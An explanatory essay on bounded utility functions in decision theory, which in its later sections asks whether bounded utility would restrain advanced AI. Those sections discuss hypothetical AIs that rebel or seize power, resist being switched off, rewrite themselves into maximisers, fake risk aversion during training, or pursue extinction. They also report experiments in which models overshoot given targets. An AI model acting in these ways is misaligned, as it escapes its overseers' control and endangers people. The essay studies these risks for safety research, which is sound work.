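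Pascal's mugging illustrates the problem. A stranger claims that we live in a simulation, asks for $5, and threatens to leave the simulation and create an enormous number of suffering people if the agent refuses. Suppose the stranger names 10^30 people and the agent gives the threat a probability of 1 in 10^20. The expected number of victims is then ten billion. If the agent lowers the probability to 1 in 10^40, the stranger can easily say 10^60 people instead.

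With bounded utility, the stranger cannot keep raising the stakes. If the worst outcome has utility 0, the best has 1, and $5 is worth a billionth, the agent should refuse whenever paying would lower the chance of the threatened harm by less than one in a billion. It may still pay if it finds the threat more believable than that. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* mentions that the agent could also defend itself by never giving in to threats, since people who give in attract more of them. But this does not help against a stranger who would carry out the plan for its own sake.

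### Making large values improbable

One reader of *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* objected that utility can be unbounded without any of these problems if large values are improbable enough. Suppose each planet in the universe is worth 1, and the probability that there are exactly n planets is 1/2^n. Utility then has no upper limit, but its expected value is

1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + … = 2

No casino in this universe could run the St Petersburg game with planets as prizes, because it cannot hand out more planets than exist. The casino's expected payout is at most 2, whatever prizes it promises. McGee's bets fail for the same reason.

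The post accepts that this works but objects that it requires a very strange prior, one that penalises big things and large numbers. De Blanc's theorem supports this objection, since algorithmic probabilities do not fall fast enough for any unbounded computable utility function. An agent could make them fall faster by reducing the probability of each hypothesis according to how much utility is at stake, but its beliefs would then depend on its desires. Two agents with the same evidence could disagree about how many planets there are because one cares about planets and the other about paper clips.

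The reader's solution also has to work for every option the agent might have. If some action would make a universe with n planets worth 2^n, that action would have infinite expected utility even with the same probabilities. A bound is more robust because it keeps every expected utility finite, whatever the agent believes and whatever it can do.

None of these arguments implies that a best option exists. They concern whether an agent can value and compare gambles consistently, and a consistent ranking of infinitely many options may have no highest one. For example, in the game of naming a number below 1, an agent can satisfy all of Savage's axioms and the Countable Sure-Thing Principle and still have no best option.

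## Objections to bounded utility

A bound keeps the expected utility of every gamble finite, but it also makes an agent turn down some gambles that look very attractive. Suppose an agent cares only about the number of good lives, N, and its utility is

u(N) = N/(N + 1,000,000)

Suppose an agent's utility is 0 when there are no good lives and 1/2 when there are a million, and approaches 1 without reaching it as the number grows. The agent can either guarantee 100 million good lives, which has a utility of about 0.9901, or take a 99 per cent chance of a larger number, with no lives otherwise. Because no number of lives has a utility of 1, the gamble is always worth less than 0.99. The agent therefore refuses it, whether the prize is a billion lives or a billion billion.

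### Timid, reckless or intransitive

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) call this kind of refusal timidity. They imagine that God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and reduces the chance of getting it by only 0.1 per cent. But after 50,000 swaps, the ticket has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, so the person will almost certainly die that night.

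Every swap looks like an improvement, yet the last ticket looks far worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas showed that any theory for ranking gambles must accept at least one of three uncomfortable results:

- Timidity: for some prize, a slight drop in the chance of getting it outweighs any increase in its size. This remains true however strictly one defines "slight".
- Recklessness: for any sure benefit and any chance, however tiny, some finite prize is so large that the tiny chance of it is better.
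- Intransitivity: some option A is better than B, and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

The argument starts with a sure benefit. If timidity is false, a larger prize can make up for a slight drop in probability, and a still larger one for the next drop. Finitely many drops can make the probability arbitrarily small. If "better than" is transitive, the resulting long shot is better than the sure benefit, which is recklessness. For an agent that maximises expected utility, timidity means that utility is bounded above, and recklessness means that it is not.

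A timid agent handles the devil's offers quite well. If it values T more years at T/(T + 100), it swaps five times and has a 99.5 per cent chance of 100,000 years. It would refuse the sixth swap however many years the devil offered. One could defend this refusal by saying that even a slight drop in the chance of something enormous is a serious loss.

Beckstead and Thomas answered this defence with a raffle example, which also applies to the agent that cares about good lives. Suppose the agent has a 10 per cent chance of winning 100 million lives. Someone offers to multiply the prize by ten, except that one win in every 100 will be faulty and yield only 99 million. Each further change multiplies the ordinary prize by ten and takes another million lives from the faulty one. After 100 changes, the agent would have a 9.9 per cent chance of winning 10^108 lives and would otherwise win none. It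 prefers the original raffle, so it must reject some change. It rejects the fifth, which would add nine trillion lives to an ordinary win and take one million from a faulty win, even though ordinary wins are 99 times as likely.

Recklessness has problems too. Beckstead and Thomas showed, without assuming expected utility theory, that a reckless agent must either judge some gamble better than every one of its possible results, as with the St Petersburg game, or violate the even more basic principle that an option is at least as good overall if its result is at least as good whatever happens. A reckless agent also prefers any chance of an infinite benefit to any finite benefit, because it would already give up the finite benefit for the same chance of a large enough finite one. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) proposes a way to compare infinite values using hyperreal numbers, which include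 infinitely large quantities of different sizes. This does not remove the reason for a bound because, as the paper acknowledges, the preference for tiny chances of infinite value remains a problem and similar problems arise with large finite values.

### Utility and the amount of a good

Under the function above, going from no lives to a million adds 0.5 to utility, while going from 100 million to 101 million adds about 0.0001. It seems wrong that the later million should matter so much less.

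The best reply is that utility represents preferences among gambles, not the amount of a good. Each life can add the same moral value, so total moral value has no limit, while utility is a bounded function of that total. The bound then describes a strong aversion to risk. The agent still chooses the outcome with more lives whenever the outcomes are certain.

This reply explains the agent's choices but does not show that they are good. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) argues for Scale Independence, the principle that multiplying all the values in two gambles by the same number should not change which is better. The agent violates this principle. It values saving a million lives for sure at 0.5 and a 90 per cent chance of saving two million at 0.6, so it takes the gamble. If both numbers of lives are multiplied by 100, the utilities are 0.990 and 0.896, so it takes the sure option.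 Wilkinson accepts that such a reversal can be reasonable for money or apples, which are only a means to something else, but not for moral value itself.

However, a defender of bounded utility has little reason to accept this principle. For agents that maximise expected utility and care about amounts from zero upwards, it permits only utility functions that are power functions, such as N or √N, all of which are unbounded. It therefore rules out bounded utility almost by assumption.

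A lower bound is harder to defend than an upper one. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) describes a coin toss that results in many unhappy lives on heads and a lollipop for one person on tails. If the outcome on heads is already close to the lower bound of utility, the agent may accept vastly more unhappy lives on heads in exchange for a second lollipop on tails. Calling this an attitude to risk does not make it more attractive. The agent could drop the lower bound and keep the upper one, but it would then again be vulnerable to Pascal's mugging through threats of ever greater suffering.

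### The Egyptology objection

Philosophers have long objected to the view that a population is better if its average well-being is higher. On this view, whether it is good to have a child today can depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, because their lives affect the average. Wilkinson argued that bounded utility has a similar problem, because how near an agent is to its bound depends on everything of value that has ever existed, including things the agent cannot affect.

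Suppose the agent can create a million good lives for certain or take a 60 per cent chance of creating three million. If there are no other good lives, the sure option is worth 0.5 and the gamble 0.45. If history already contains 100 million good lives, the sure option is worth 0.99020 and the gamble 0.99027. The better option therefore depends on how many good lives there were in the past, so the agent should study ancient history before it decides, even though neither option changes the past.

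A stranger result, adapted from Beckstead and Thomas, follows from the choice at the start of this section. Suppose a distant galaxy contains 100 million good lives with a probability of 99 per cent and is otherwise empty. The agent cannot affect it, but has two options here:

- create 100 million lives if the galaxy is empty
- create a billion billion lives if the galaxy is inhabited

The first option guarantees a total of 100 million lives, worth 0.9901. The second leaves a 1 per cent chance of no lives at all, so it is worth less than 0.99. The agent therefore prefers a 1 per cent chance of creating 100 million lives to a 99 per cent chance of creating ten billion times as many.

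One reply is that ordinary choices are too small for this to matter. Over a small range, the utility function is almost linear, so a richer history shrinks the gains from all options by nearly the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* similarly thought the objection less serious for an agent that adds value gradually and can see its returns falling. The reply is reasonable if the agent knows its history, or if its uncertainty about history is unrelated to what its options will achieve.

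The choice of function also matters. With 1 − e^(−N/1,000,000), adding a known number of past lives multiplies every option's shortfall from the bound by the same factor, so they never change how the options rank. However, this function is bounded below only if total value cannot fall below some fixed level. It also gives the same answer as before in the galaxy example, where each option's result depends on whether the distant lives exist.

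In the forum discussion *How do bounded utility functions work if you are uncertain*, one commenter replies that evaluating ancient Egypt is equally impractical with bounded and unbounded utility. This misses the point of the objection, because if every life adds the same utility, past lives add the same amount to each option and cancel out, so nobody needs to evaluate them.

They do not always cancel out, though. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) examined separability, the principle behind the objection, which holds that adding the same unaffected background to two options never changes which is better, even if the agent is unsure about that background. Suppose a coin decides whether someone plays a St Petersburg game here. Under option H they play on heads, and under option T they play on tails, so the options are equally good. Now suppose that, whichever option is chosen,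 a distant place has exactly the winnings that H would produce here. Under H, the total is 0 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Under T, the total is 2 instead of 0 with probability 1/2, and the rest is the same. T is now better, so the distant place has changed the ranking.

Agents with unbounded utility therefore cannot satisfy separability in every case either, unless they deny that T is better. Wilkinson (2023), in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, maintains that the argument's premises can still be defended. Even if they cannot, agents with bounded utility violate separability in simpler cases. The galaxy example needs just two possible states of the world, while an agent that values every life equally violates separability only in gambles like the St Petersburg game.

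### Long shots that a bound encourages

A bound on utility can let tiny probabilities dominate decisions, although people often favour a bound to prevent this. Beckstead and Thomas described a utopia whose historians are almost certain that past generations lived well too, but cannot quite rule out that someone falsified the records. Under the first function above, one more good life adds about 100 million times as much utility if the past contained no good lives as if it contained ten billion. The agent may therefore choose an action that helps a few people only if the records were falsified over one that helps everyone alive if the records are accurate.

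Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argued that such cases are common. A voter's candidate usually has a moderate chance of winning already, and one vote raises that chance by a tiny amount, so the voter is not choosing between certain defeat and a tiny chance of victory.

Suppose a future has value x and the agent's utility is x/(1 + |x|), which always lies between −1 and 1. The future is equally likely to have a value of 1,000 or −1,000. The agent can either improve both possible futures by 1 or shift a one-in-a-million probability from the bad future to the good one. The sure improvement adds only about 0.000001 to expected utility, because the function is almost flat at both values. The shift in probability adds about 0.000002, so the agent chooses the shift. An agent whose utility is simply x would choose the sure improvement, which adds 1 to its expected utility, while the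 shift adds only 0.002.

A bound therefore limits the absolute value of a tiny chance, but it may reduce the value of the alternative even more. Tarsney proved that a theory cannot always refuse such trades without violating one of three modest principles: preferences are not circular, a weak dominance principle holds, and any outcome can be made better or worse. He suggested that people who dislike these trades should allow some options to go unranked.

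### A choice that is worse for everyone

Kosonen found a conflict between bounded utility and the interests of the people it is supposed to serve. The argument has three premises:

- One population is better than another exactly when its total well-being is higher.
- The agent ranks gambles by expected utility, and its utility is a bounded function of total well-being.
- If a gamble is at least as good for everyone and better for someone, it is better overall. Economists call this rule ex ante Pareto, where "ex ante" means before anyone knows the result.

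Suppose a million people can either have one unit of well-being each for certain, or face a single coin toss that gives each of them 2.2 units on heads and none on tails. The coin toss gives each person 1.1 units on average, so it is better for everyone if each person's interests depend on their expected well-being. But suppose an agent maximizes expected utility, and its utility is W/(W + 1,000,000), where W is total well-being. The sure option then has an expected utility of 0.5 and the coin toss about 0.34, so the agent chooses the option that is worse in expectation for every person.

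Kosonen showed that the conflict remains even if people are averse to risk too, though one might think their aversion means the coin toss is not better for them. Suppose Alice values her own well-being, w, at w/(w + 1), and the agent uses the same function for total well-being. She can have 1 unit for certain, or a coin toss between 3 units on heads and half a unit on tails. The sure unit is worth 0.5 and the coin toss 0.54, so both Alice and the agent prefer the toss if she is the only person.

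Now suppose that other people will have a total of 99 units on heads and none on tails, whatever the agent chooses for Alice. On heads, Alice's two extra units add only 0.0002 to the agent's utility, while on tails her loss of half a unit still subtracts 0.17. The agent therefore refuses the coin toss, although it is better for Alice and doesn't affect anyone else.

No other attitude to risk would help. Alice might face an even chance of gaining or losing some fixed amount of well-being. If she finds this at least as good as no change, the agent can always agree with her only if each extra step in total well-being adds at least as much utility as the last. Its utility then has no upper bound. If she finds the gamble no better than no change, each step down must remove at least as much utility as the last, so the agent's utility has no lower bound.

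This is closely related to a theorem the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. If each person's good and the overall good both satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and the Pareto rule holds, overall utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. When people count equally and there is no limit to how many there could be, that sum has no limit either. Ranking populations by average well-being avoids the conflict if individual utility is bounded, but it brings back the original Egyptology objection.

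Unbounded utility does not fully satisfy everyone's interests either. Zachary Goodsell proved in 2021 that three principles conflict when applied to gambles over population size that resemble the St Petersburg game. The first is that better chances of better outcomes make a gamble better, and the second is that it does not matter which people are well off. The third, a relative of the Pareto rule, is that two gambles are equally good if every possible person has the same prospects in both. Kosonen's conflict, however, arises with a single coin toss and small, finite amounts. It is a serious objection to bounded utility as a guide to acting for others, but has less force against someone with bounded utility who is deciding only about their own life.

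### Where to set the bound

The scale of utility is arbitrary, so whether a bound is low or high depends on how much of a good the agent needs before its utility levels off. With the function N/(N + K), utility reaches half its bound at K lives. A reader of *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* argued that any choice of bound is unsatisfactory. If the bound is low enough to matter in practice, the agent seems indifferent to large numbers, and if it is extremely high, the agent behaves as if there were no bound. The table tests this argument with two choices.

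| Halfway point, K | 100 million lives for certain, or a 99% chance of a trillion? | One life for certain, or a 1 in 10^20 chance of 10^30? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | certain | certain |
| 10^15 | gamble | certain |
| 10^40 | gamble | gamble |

The middle row shows an alternative to the two extremes. With K at 10^15, the agent treats a trillion lives as far better than 100 million, but will not give up even one sure life for a chance smaller than 1 in 10^15. However, this value of K does not follow from the axioms of expected utility theory. Someone who chooses it because it gives acceptable answers cannot use those answers as independent support for it.

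The choice has large effects in economics. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) weighs economic growth from advanced AI against the risk of human extinction. It uses a standard utility function for consumption, C:

(C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ)

The number θ determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Utility is unbounded if θ is 1 or less, and bounded above by 1/(θ − 1) if θ is greater than 1. The paper favors values above 1, which make growth much less likely to outweigh the loss from extinction.

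For example, suppose people who now consume 10 units face a one-off choice about whether to risk extinction for greater wealth. Extinction and consuming 1 unit both have a utility of 0. If θ is 2, people's present utility is 0.9 and the bound is 1, so no amount of wealth justifies an extinction risk of more than 10 per cent. If θ is 1, the utility function is logarithmic, and enough wealth would justify any risk short of certainty. But the 10 per cent limit depends on which level of consumption is assumed to be no better than extinction. If people now consume 100 times that level and θ is 2, the limit is 1 per cent.

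Another way to look for a bound is to ask whether one's own values level off. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* relies mainly on such introspection. When its author imagines repeatedly improving a utopia, the changes seem to approach an optimum, whereas someone who valued only paper clips could always add more. A reader wondered whether this feeling merely reflects how quickly people get used to pleasures. The experiment on how much people would pay to save birds also suggests caution, since feelings can level off when the good at stake does not. Introspection is better evidence about what a person wants for themselves than about how much a billion other lives matter.

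An agent near its bound may also seem too easily satisfied. Suppose a powerful AI system judges that it already has 99.999 per cent of achievable utility, and then discovers that the universe is much larger than it thought. With K at a million, it reaches this level at about 100 billion good lives. If the new regions could hold 10^20 more, filling them would add less than 0.00001 to its utility, so it might see little point in expanding further.

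With an asymptotic bound, the agent would still expand if this required no sacrifice and carried no risk, because more lives are always better. Expanding might even protect the lives that already exist. But the agent would not accept more than about a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing everything, however large the new regions were. An agent with a flat cap that it was certain to reach anyway would not accept any such risk. Raising K to 10^15 would postpone the 1 in 100,000 limit until there were about 10^20 good lives.

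## Whether bounded utility would restrain advanced AI systems

Bounded utility might make powerful AI systems safer, because an AI close to its upper bound has little to gain from a larger universe. This hope combines two claims. The first is that an AI with bounded utility would stop once it had done enough. The second is that it would choose a safe payment over a risky attempt to seize power. The second claim is easier to defend, because a bound changes which risks an agent will accept but does not always give it a reason to stop.

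### An AI that has to make ten paper clips

Suppose an AI gets a utility of 1 if at least ten paper clips exist and 0 otherwise. One might expect it to make ten and stop. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that an AI with a limited goal of this kind might never stop. Applied to ten paper clips, his argument has five premises:

1. The AI maximises expected utility.
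2. Its utility depends on how many paper clips there really are, not on how many it has counted.
3. It is never completely certain that there are ten.
4. It can always do something more to make success slightly more probable.
5. Doing so costs it nothing.

If all five are true, the AI always has a reason to keep acting. It can count the paper clips again, test its cameras, make some spares and then guard the paper clips. The flat cap doesn't help because no action is certain to reach it, as in the game where naming n leads to Hell with probability 1/n. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong likewise expected an AI with a capped goal to "obsessively count" its paper clips.

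Whether checking itself reduces utility makes a large difference. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the AI has failed, and each check halves that chance. The nth check then raises the probability of success by 0.01/2^n. If each check reduces utility by 0.000001, the 13th is worthwhile because it adds about 0.0000012. The 14th would add only about 0.0000006, so the AI stops after 13.

| Cost of each check | Checks before the AI stops | Remaining chance of failure |
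|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3 | 1 in 800 |
| 0.000001 | 13 | about 1 in 820,000 |
| 0.000000001 | 23 | about 1 in 840 million |
| 0 | no limit | ever closer to 0 |

The AI will stop checking if each check lowers its own utility by any fixed amount, as in other searches with a capped value. Making that loss a thousand times smaller adds only ten more checks. Harm to people therefore gives the AI a reason to stop only if its utility function gives weight to that harm.

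A designer could add a penalty for such harm, and a cap makes this easier. Once the chance of failure is 1 per cent, all further measures together can add at most 0.01 to expected utility, so a penalty of more than 0.01 would deter the AI from any harmful measure. If the AI instead got 1 unit of utility for every paper clip, a large enough factory would outweigh any fixed penalty. With or without a cap, the designer still has to define harm.

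An AI that never stops isn't necessarily dangerous, because recounting ten paper clips uses little more than electricity. But harmless checks may soon stop helping, and then the AI can become more certain only by acquiring more computers or preventing people from switching it off.

The cap does discourage measures that could backfire. If the remaining chance of failure is 1 in 820,000, the AI will reject any plan that has a greater chance of provoking people into destroying the paper clips. One reader of Armstrong's post suggested that an AI with a modest target might make modest requests instead of trying to take over the world, because people would resist a takeover. This is plausible for an AI that people could defeat, but not for one that could take control without real risk.

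### Satisficers that become maximisers

A designer could also reject the first premise and build a satisficer, which does not maximise anything. Armstrong described one whose goal is an expected total of nine paper clips. Once it assigns a 90 per cent probability to having made ten, the expected total is nine, and it has no reason to count them again.

Armstrong then argued that such an AI might turn itself into a maximiser. A maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes takes a worse one. The AI can therefore expect at least as many paper clips if it becomes a maximiser, unless others punish it for being one. If it can rewrite its own program, becoming a maximiser may be an easier way to reach its target than working out a complicated plan. Armstrong concluded that satisficers are probably as dangerous as maximisers unless designers rule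 out every version of this self-modification.

Several readers objected that an AI that already expects to meet its target has no reason to change. A commenter called BruceyB replied with a case in which it does. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paper clips, enters a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, she can accept nine or turn them down and get ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss her expected total is 8.5. A maximiser would take the ten, which raises the expected total to 9. Sally can therefore meet her target only by becoming a maximiser before the toss.

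Another commenter pointed out that Sally does not need to rewrite herself if she can choose a whole plan in advance and keep to it, because she can plan to turn down the nine. Armstrong accepted this, but noted that she would then already be acting like a maximiser.

Part of the disagreement was about where to apply the cap. Armstrong's satisficer applies it to the expected number of paper clips:

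min(E[paper clips], 9)

A maximiser with a flat cap applies it to each possible outcome and then takes the average:

E[min(paper clips, 9)]

A 1 in 10^100 chance of 10^101 paper clips is good enough under the first formula, because the expected number is ten, but it is worth only 9 × 10^(−100) under the second. The second formula also gives Sally no reason to change, since nine paper clips and ten have the same value under it. But an AI that follows the second formula is a maximiser with a capped goal, so Bostrom's argument applies to it.

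Despite the title of Armstrong's post, his argument shows only that a satisficer may become a maximiser, not that it wants to. In a later post, *Agents that don't become maximisers*, he explained that a satisficer that can meet its target can always do so by following the maximiser's plan, although a plan that meets the target need not maximise. Its designer can't predict whether it will choose the maximiser's plan or a harmless one. The satisficer might also build a separate maximiser, which could carry on after the satisficer had met its target.

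Adding a rule that the AI must never let its expected utility fall below the target can make things worse. The AI could blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the target, because no new information could then lower its estimate.

Armstrong's later post describes an agent that does have a reason not to become a maximiser, because it wants its expected utility to stay within a range, such as 4 to 6. In his example, one of three actions with utilities of 0, 5 and 10 is removed at random, and the agent chooses between the other two. A maximiser would average about 8.3, which is above the range. The agent can average exactly 5 by choosing 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0. These preferences are circular, so no maximiser could have them.

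This design does not exclude extreme plans either. A commenter worried that the agent would gather resources to become 99.999 per cent sure of staying in its range instead of 99.9 per cent. Armstrong replied that it would not need to, since a 90 per cent chance of utility 1 is enough if the range is, say, 0.8 to 1. But he accepted that nothing would stop it from doing so, and that it could also pursue an extreme plan and deliberately add enough inefficiency to bring its average utility down.

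### Maximising without seizing resources

The argument about ten paper clips assumes that the AI cares about the state of the world and can act on it in many ways. Expected utility theory requires neither. For example, a robot that twitches all day maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to twitching and 0 to everything else.

A utility function can depend on what an AI does as well as on what happens as a result. Suppose a trading program gets a utility of 1 for copying what a brilliant trader would do if that is legal, and for making no trade otherwise. It could make a lot of money, but it would have no reason to take control of the stock exchange. A program's options can also be limited. A chess program that can only submit legal moves can beat any human player, but it never tries to distract its opponent.

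These examples refute the claim that every maximiser would seize resources, but they do not show that developers will build harmless ones. Training an AI on results is often easier than training it on conduct. A trading firm learns its profits every day, while a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. A developer could train one AI on results alone, then train a second to imitate the first except where the first breaks the rules. This might roughly double the cost of training, and the second AI would come too late if the first were already powerful enough to do serious harm. An AI that runs a company also needs far more options than a chess program.

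### Language models with a target level

Language models have no explicit utility function that a developer could cap, so developers have to convey a target through training, instructions and feedback. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, would keep to such targets. Each model did four tasks ten times each, with 100 steps per run. At every step, the model received the rules and the full history of its actions and rewards, and answered with one or two whole numbers.

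In one task, each model had to keep a quantity near a target. At each step the model could add any amount, and the quantity then changed randomly by between −5 and +3. The model earned a point for every unit it added, but whenever the quantity was more than ten units from the target, the model lost ten points for each unit of that distance. Both models mostly succeeded.

Both models did much worse with two such quantities, although the two were independent, and tended to push one far above its target of 100. In one run, GPT-4o mini started to add too much of the second quantity at step 8. It added 15 units at step 31, 20 at step 32 and 25 at step 33, and kept increasing the amount, with a few pauses, until it added 325 at step 99. That step earned it 325 points and lost it about 110,000 for overshooting. It finished 10,978 units above the target.

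In another task, the model collected two goods with no target amount. Each further unit of a good brought a smaller reward, and the model lost points if its totals were unequal. It could collect up to ten units per step. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku collected both goods at first but only the first good from step 11, finishing with 1,076 units of one and 154 of the other. Stating in the instructions that balance was necessary improved performance, but similar failures still occurred.

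Pihlakas and Kuriakose showed that these failures happen, but they did not report how often each one occurred, and in some runs the models succeeded throughout. Both models are also much weaker than the best models of 2026.

These failures differ from the one Bostrom predicted, in which an AI with a capped goal might make extra paper clips to be more certain of having enough. The models here could see the exact quantities and lost points for overshooting. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggested that the models may have copied their own earlier actions or defaulted to maximising. Explaining a target to the models and penalising them for overshooting did not reliably make them behave as if their utility were capped.

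A target can also be too high. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies a mathematical model of an agent that compares its rewards with a target, and finds that the agent's exploration does not settle when the target is too high. The paper therefore also examines how to adjust the target based on experience. A designer may not know in advance which targets an AI can reach.

### A safe payment or a chance of everything

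The second claim can hold even for an AI that always wants more. Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill defend a version of it in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026). They consider an AI that has a goal its developers did not intend, such as making paper clips. If it pursued this goal openly, the developers would modify it or shut it down, so it has little to lose by rebelling. Thornley and MacAskill propose giving it something to lose by paying it for its work and letting it spend the money largely as it likes.

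This would take a huge amount of resources if the AI valued every unit equally. With a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe, it would refuse any guaranteed share smaller than half. Diminishing returns are not enough to solve this, because an AI whose utility was the square root of its resources would still refuse anything less than a quarter of the universe.

Thornley and MacAskill therefore recommend training AIs to be risk-averse in resources, with a utility function that is bounded above:

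u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future pay, and α determines how quickly utility levels off. If α is 0.01, the AI prefers a sure $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. But it prefers an even chance of $10 or nothing to a sure $4, because utility rises almost in a straight line over such small sums.

Suppose this AI has a 50 per cent chance of gaining unlimited wealth by rebelling, and gets nothing if it fails. Its utility never exceeds 1, so rebelling has an expected utility of at most 0.5. If it cooperates, it thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that people will keep their promise to pay it x dollars. It otherwise gets nothing. Cooperating is better if

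0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

Dividing both sides by 0.51 and rearranging gives

e^(−0.01x) < 1/51

Taking natural logarithms then gives

x > 100 × ln 51 ≈ 393.2

A promise of $394 is therefore enough, even though the AI thinks there is a 49 per cent chance that nobody will pay. If it discounts future pay by 10 per cent a year, the $394 is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day. The AI's choice is an extreme case of timidity, which is what bounded utility is meant to produce here.

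More generally, let p be the probability that the AI gets paid if it cooperates, and q the probability that a rebellion succeeds. The AI cooperates for any payment above

(1/α) × ln(p/(p − q))

as long as p is greater than q. The table rounds these payments up.

| Chance of payment | Chance of successful rebellion | Payment needed if α = 0.01 | Payment needed if α = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 50% | $394 | $3.94 million |
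| 90% | 50% | $82 | $820,000 |
| 99% | 90% | $240 | $2.4 million |
| 99% | 98% | $460 | $4.6 million |
| 99% | 99% or more | none is enough | none is enough |

An α of 0.000001 makes the AI much less risk-averse, but the payments might still be affordable. For the first row, the equivalent wage is about $1,000 a day. Thornley and MacAskill think a day's work by a superintelligent AI would be worth more than that. Developers therefore do not have to get α exactly right.

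Humans could also pay an AI to help with safety. Suppose solving a safety problem would lower the AI's chance of a successful rebellion from 50 to 49 per cent. An AI that valued resources linearly would want almost 2 per cent of the universe in return. The AI with an α of 0.01 would solve the problem for $1.99.

### Too much risk aversion

If α is too high, the AI may prefer to steal. Thornley and MacAskill compare a 51 per cent chance of getting $394 by cooperating with a 99 per cent chance of getting $10 by stealing. With an α of 0.01, cooperating has an expected utility of 0.50 and stealing only 0.09. But if α is above about 0.07, the AI values $10 enough to prefer stealing, which is more likely to succeed.

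The function also has no lower bound if the quantity it depends on can be negative. Thornley and MacAskill imagine an AI that likes blue paper clips and dislikes red ones. Its utility is the same function, applied to the number of blue paper clips minus the number of red ones. With an α of 0.01, a world with 2,000 red paper clips and no blue ones has a utility of about −485 million. The AI would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paper clips to avoid a 1 in 100 million chance of that world.

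This kind of risk aversion could interfere with good values. An AI that cared only about human welfare might refuse a very beneficial instruction because it carried a tiny risk of a terrible future. It might even try to drive humanity extinct to prevent a worse fate. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise developers not to combine such risk aversion with the goal of maximising welfare. They think it better suits an AI that follows instructions within set limits.

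Critics also worry that an AI that avoided risks with resources might be bad at making AI safe or running a large company, since both require taking some of these risks. Thornley and MacAskill reply that the AI needs to be risk-averse only about its own resources. Hedge fund traders, for example, are cautious with their own money, but their firms design bonuses that encourage them to take risks with the fund's money.

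Paying an AI for safety research depends on being able to tell good work from bad. Critics point out that an AI motivated by pay will do work only as good as its employer can measure, and safety research is hard to judge. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying for such work later, when people can assess it. If the delay were five years, the promised payment would have to rise from $394 to about $633.

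### Whether training would work

Developers could train an AI to be risk-averse by offering it real gambles and rewarding the choices that fit the chosen utility function. Thornley and MacAskill also propose paying AIs during ordinary training, using a formula under which the policy that maximizes expected reward also maximizes expected utility. They argue that risk aversion is easier to train than good values, because developers can calculate exactly which gamble the AI should choose.

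The hardest part is getting an AI's caution to carry over from small gambles to much larger ones, which is necessary because developers cannot safely offer it a real chance to take over the world. Thornley and MacAskill suggest training on prizes below $1,000 and then testing on prizes of up to $100,000. They report that, in early experiments by Kristina Zhang and colleagues, language models trained on low stakes were substantially but imperfectly risk-averse about astronomically high ones. This is encouraging, but the high-stakes choices were hypothetical, and the models had no real opportunity to rebel.

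An AI that already had ambitious goals could also pretend to be risk-averse during training. Thornley and MacAskill hope that risk aversion is simple enough to train before an AI can deceive its developers in this way. They cite an experiment in which GPT-4o learned to make risk-averse choices from 32 examples. Critics doubt that this risk aversion would carry over if an AI's other goals were badly wrong.

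### Rival offers and threats

If a few hundred dollars can buy an AI's loyalty, an outsider might be able to buy it too, but being richer than the developers gives the outsider little advantage. If the AI thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that its developers will pay it $394 and a 50 per cent chance that the outsider will deliver, even an offer of the whole universe is not enough. The AI has to trust the outsider more than it trusts the developers, and it might suspect that the offer is a test.

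Threats are more troubling, such as a foreign power threatening to destroy the AI's data centres unless the AI secretly helps it. Defenders of the proposal reply that the developers can watch the AI more closely than an outsider can, and can stop paying it if it betrays them. One critic responded that the AI would then have reason to fear its developers as well. They might cut off its pay by mistake or after a change of policy, and this risk would add up over the years, while the AI would need to escape only once. Defenders answer that the AI cares almost entirely about its next $400. At $10 a day, it would earn that in 40 days, so distant dangers would matter little to it.

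Cooperation may also leave the AI exposed to disasters that it could prevent by taking over. Thornley and MacAskill consider a 20 per cent chance of a disaster that a successful rebellion would prevent but a payment would only soften. The chance that the disaster strikes with full force is 10 per cent if the AI rebels and 9.8 per cent if it cooperates, because cooperating gives it a 51 per cent chance of being able to soften the disaster. With a payment of $394, the AI still narrowly prefers to cooperate. This assumes that the money would be useful in a disaster, but a few hundred dollars would make no difference if everything depended on winning a war.

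### Always a little more

Even a well-paid AI would want more, because its utility function, 1 − e^(−αw), has no maximum. If α is 0.01, an AI with $800 has a utility of about 0.9997, and another dollar adds about 0.000003. It would take that dollar if doing so had no drawbacks or risks. Thornley and MacAskill accept that it might be better to create AIs that do not want resources at all. They think this would be difficult, because resources are useful for almost any goal and AIs often have to acquire them to complete their training tasks.

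With a flat cap at $800, the AI would no longer want one more dollar, but it would still want to make its $800 more secure, like the AI that keeps checking its ten paper clips.

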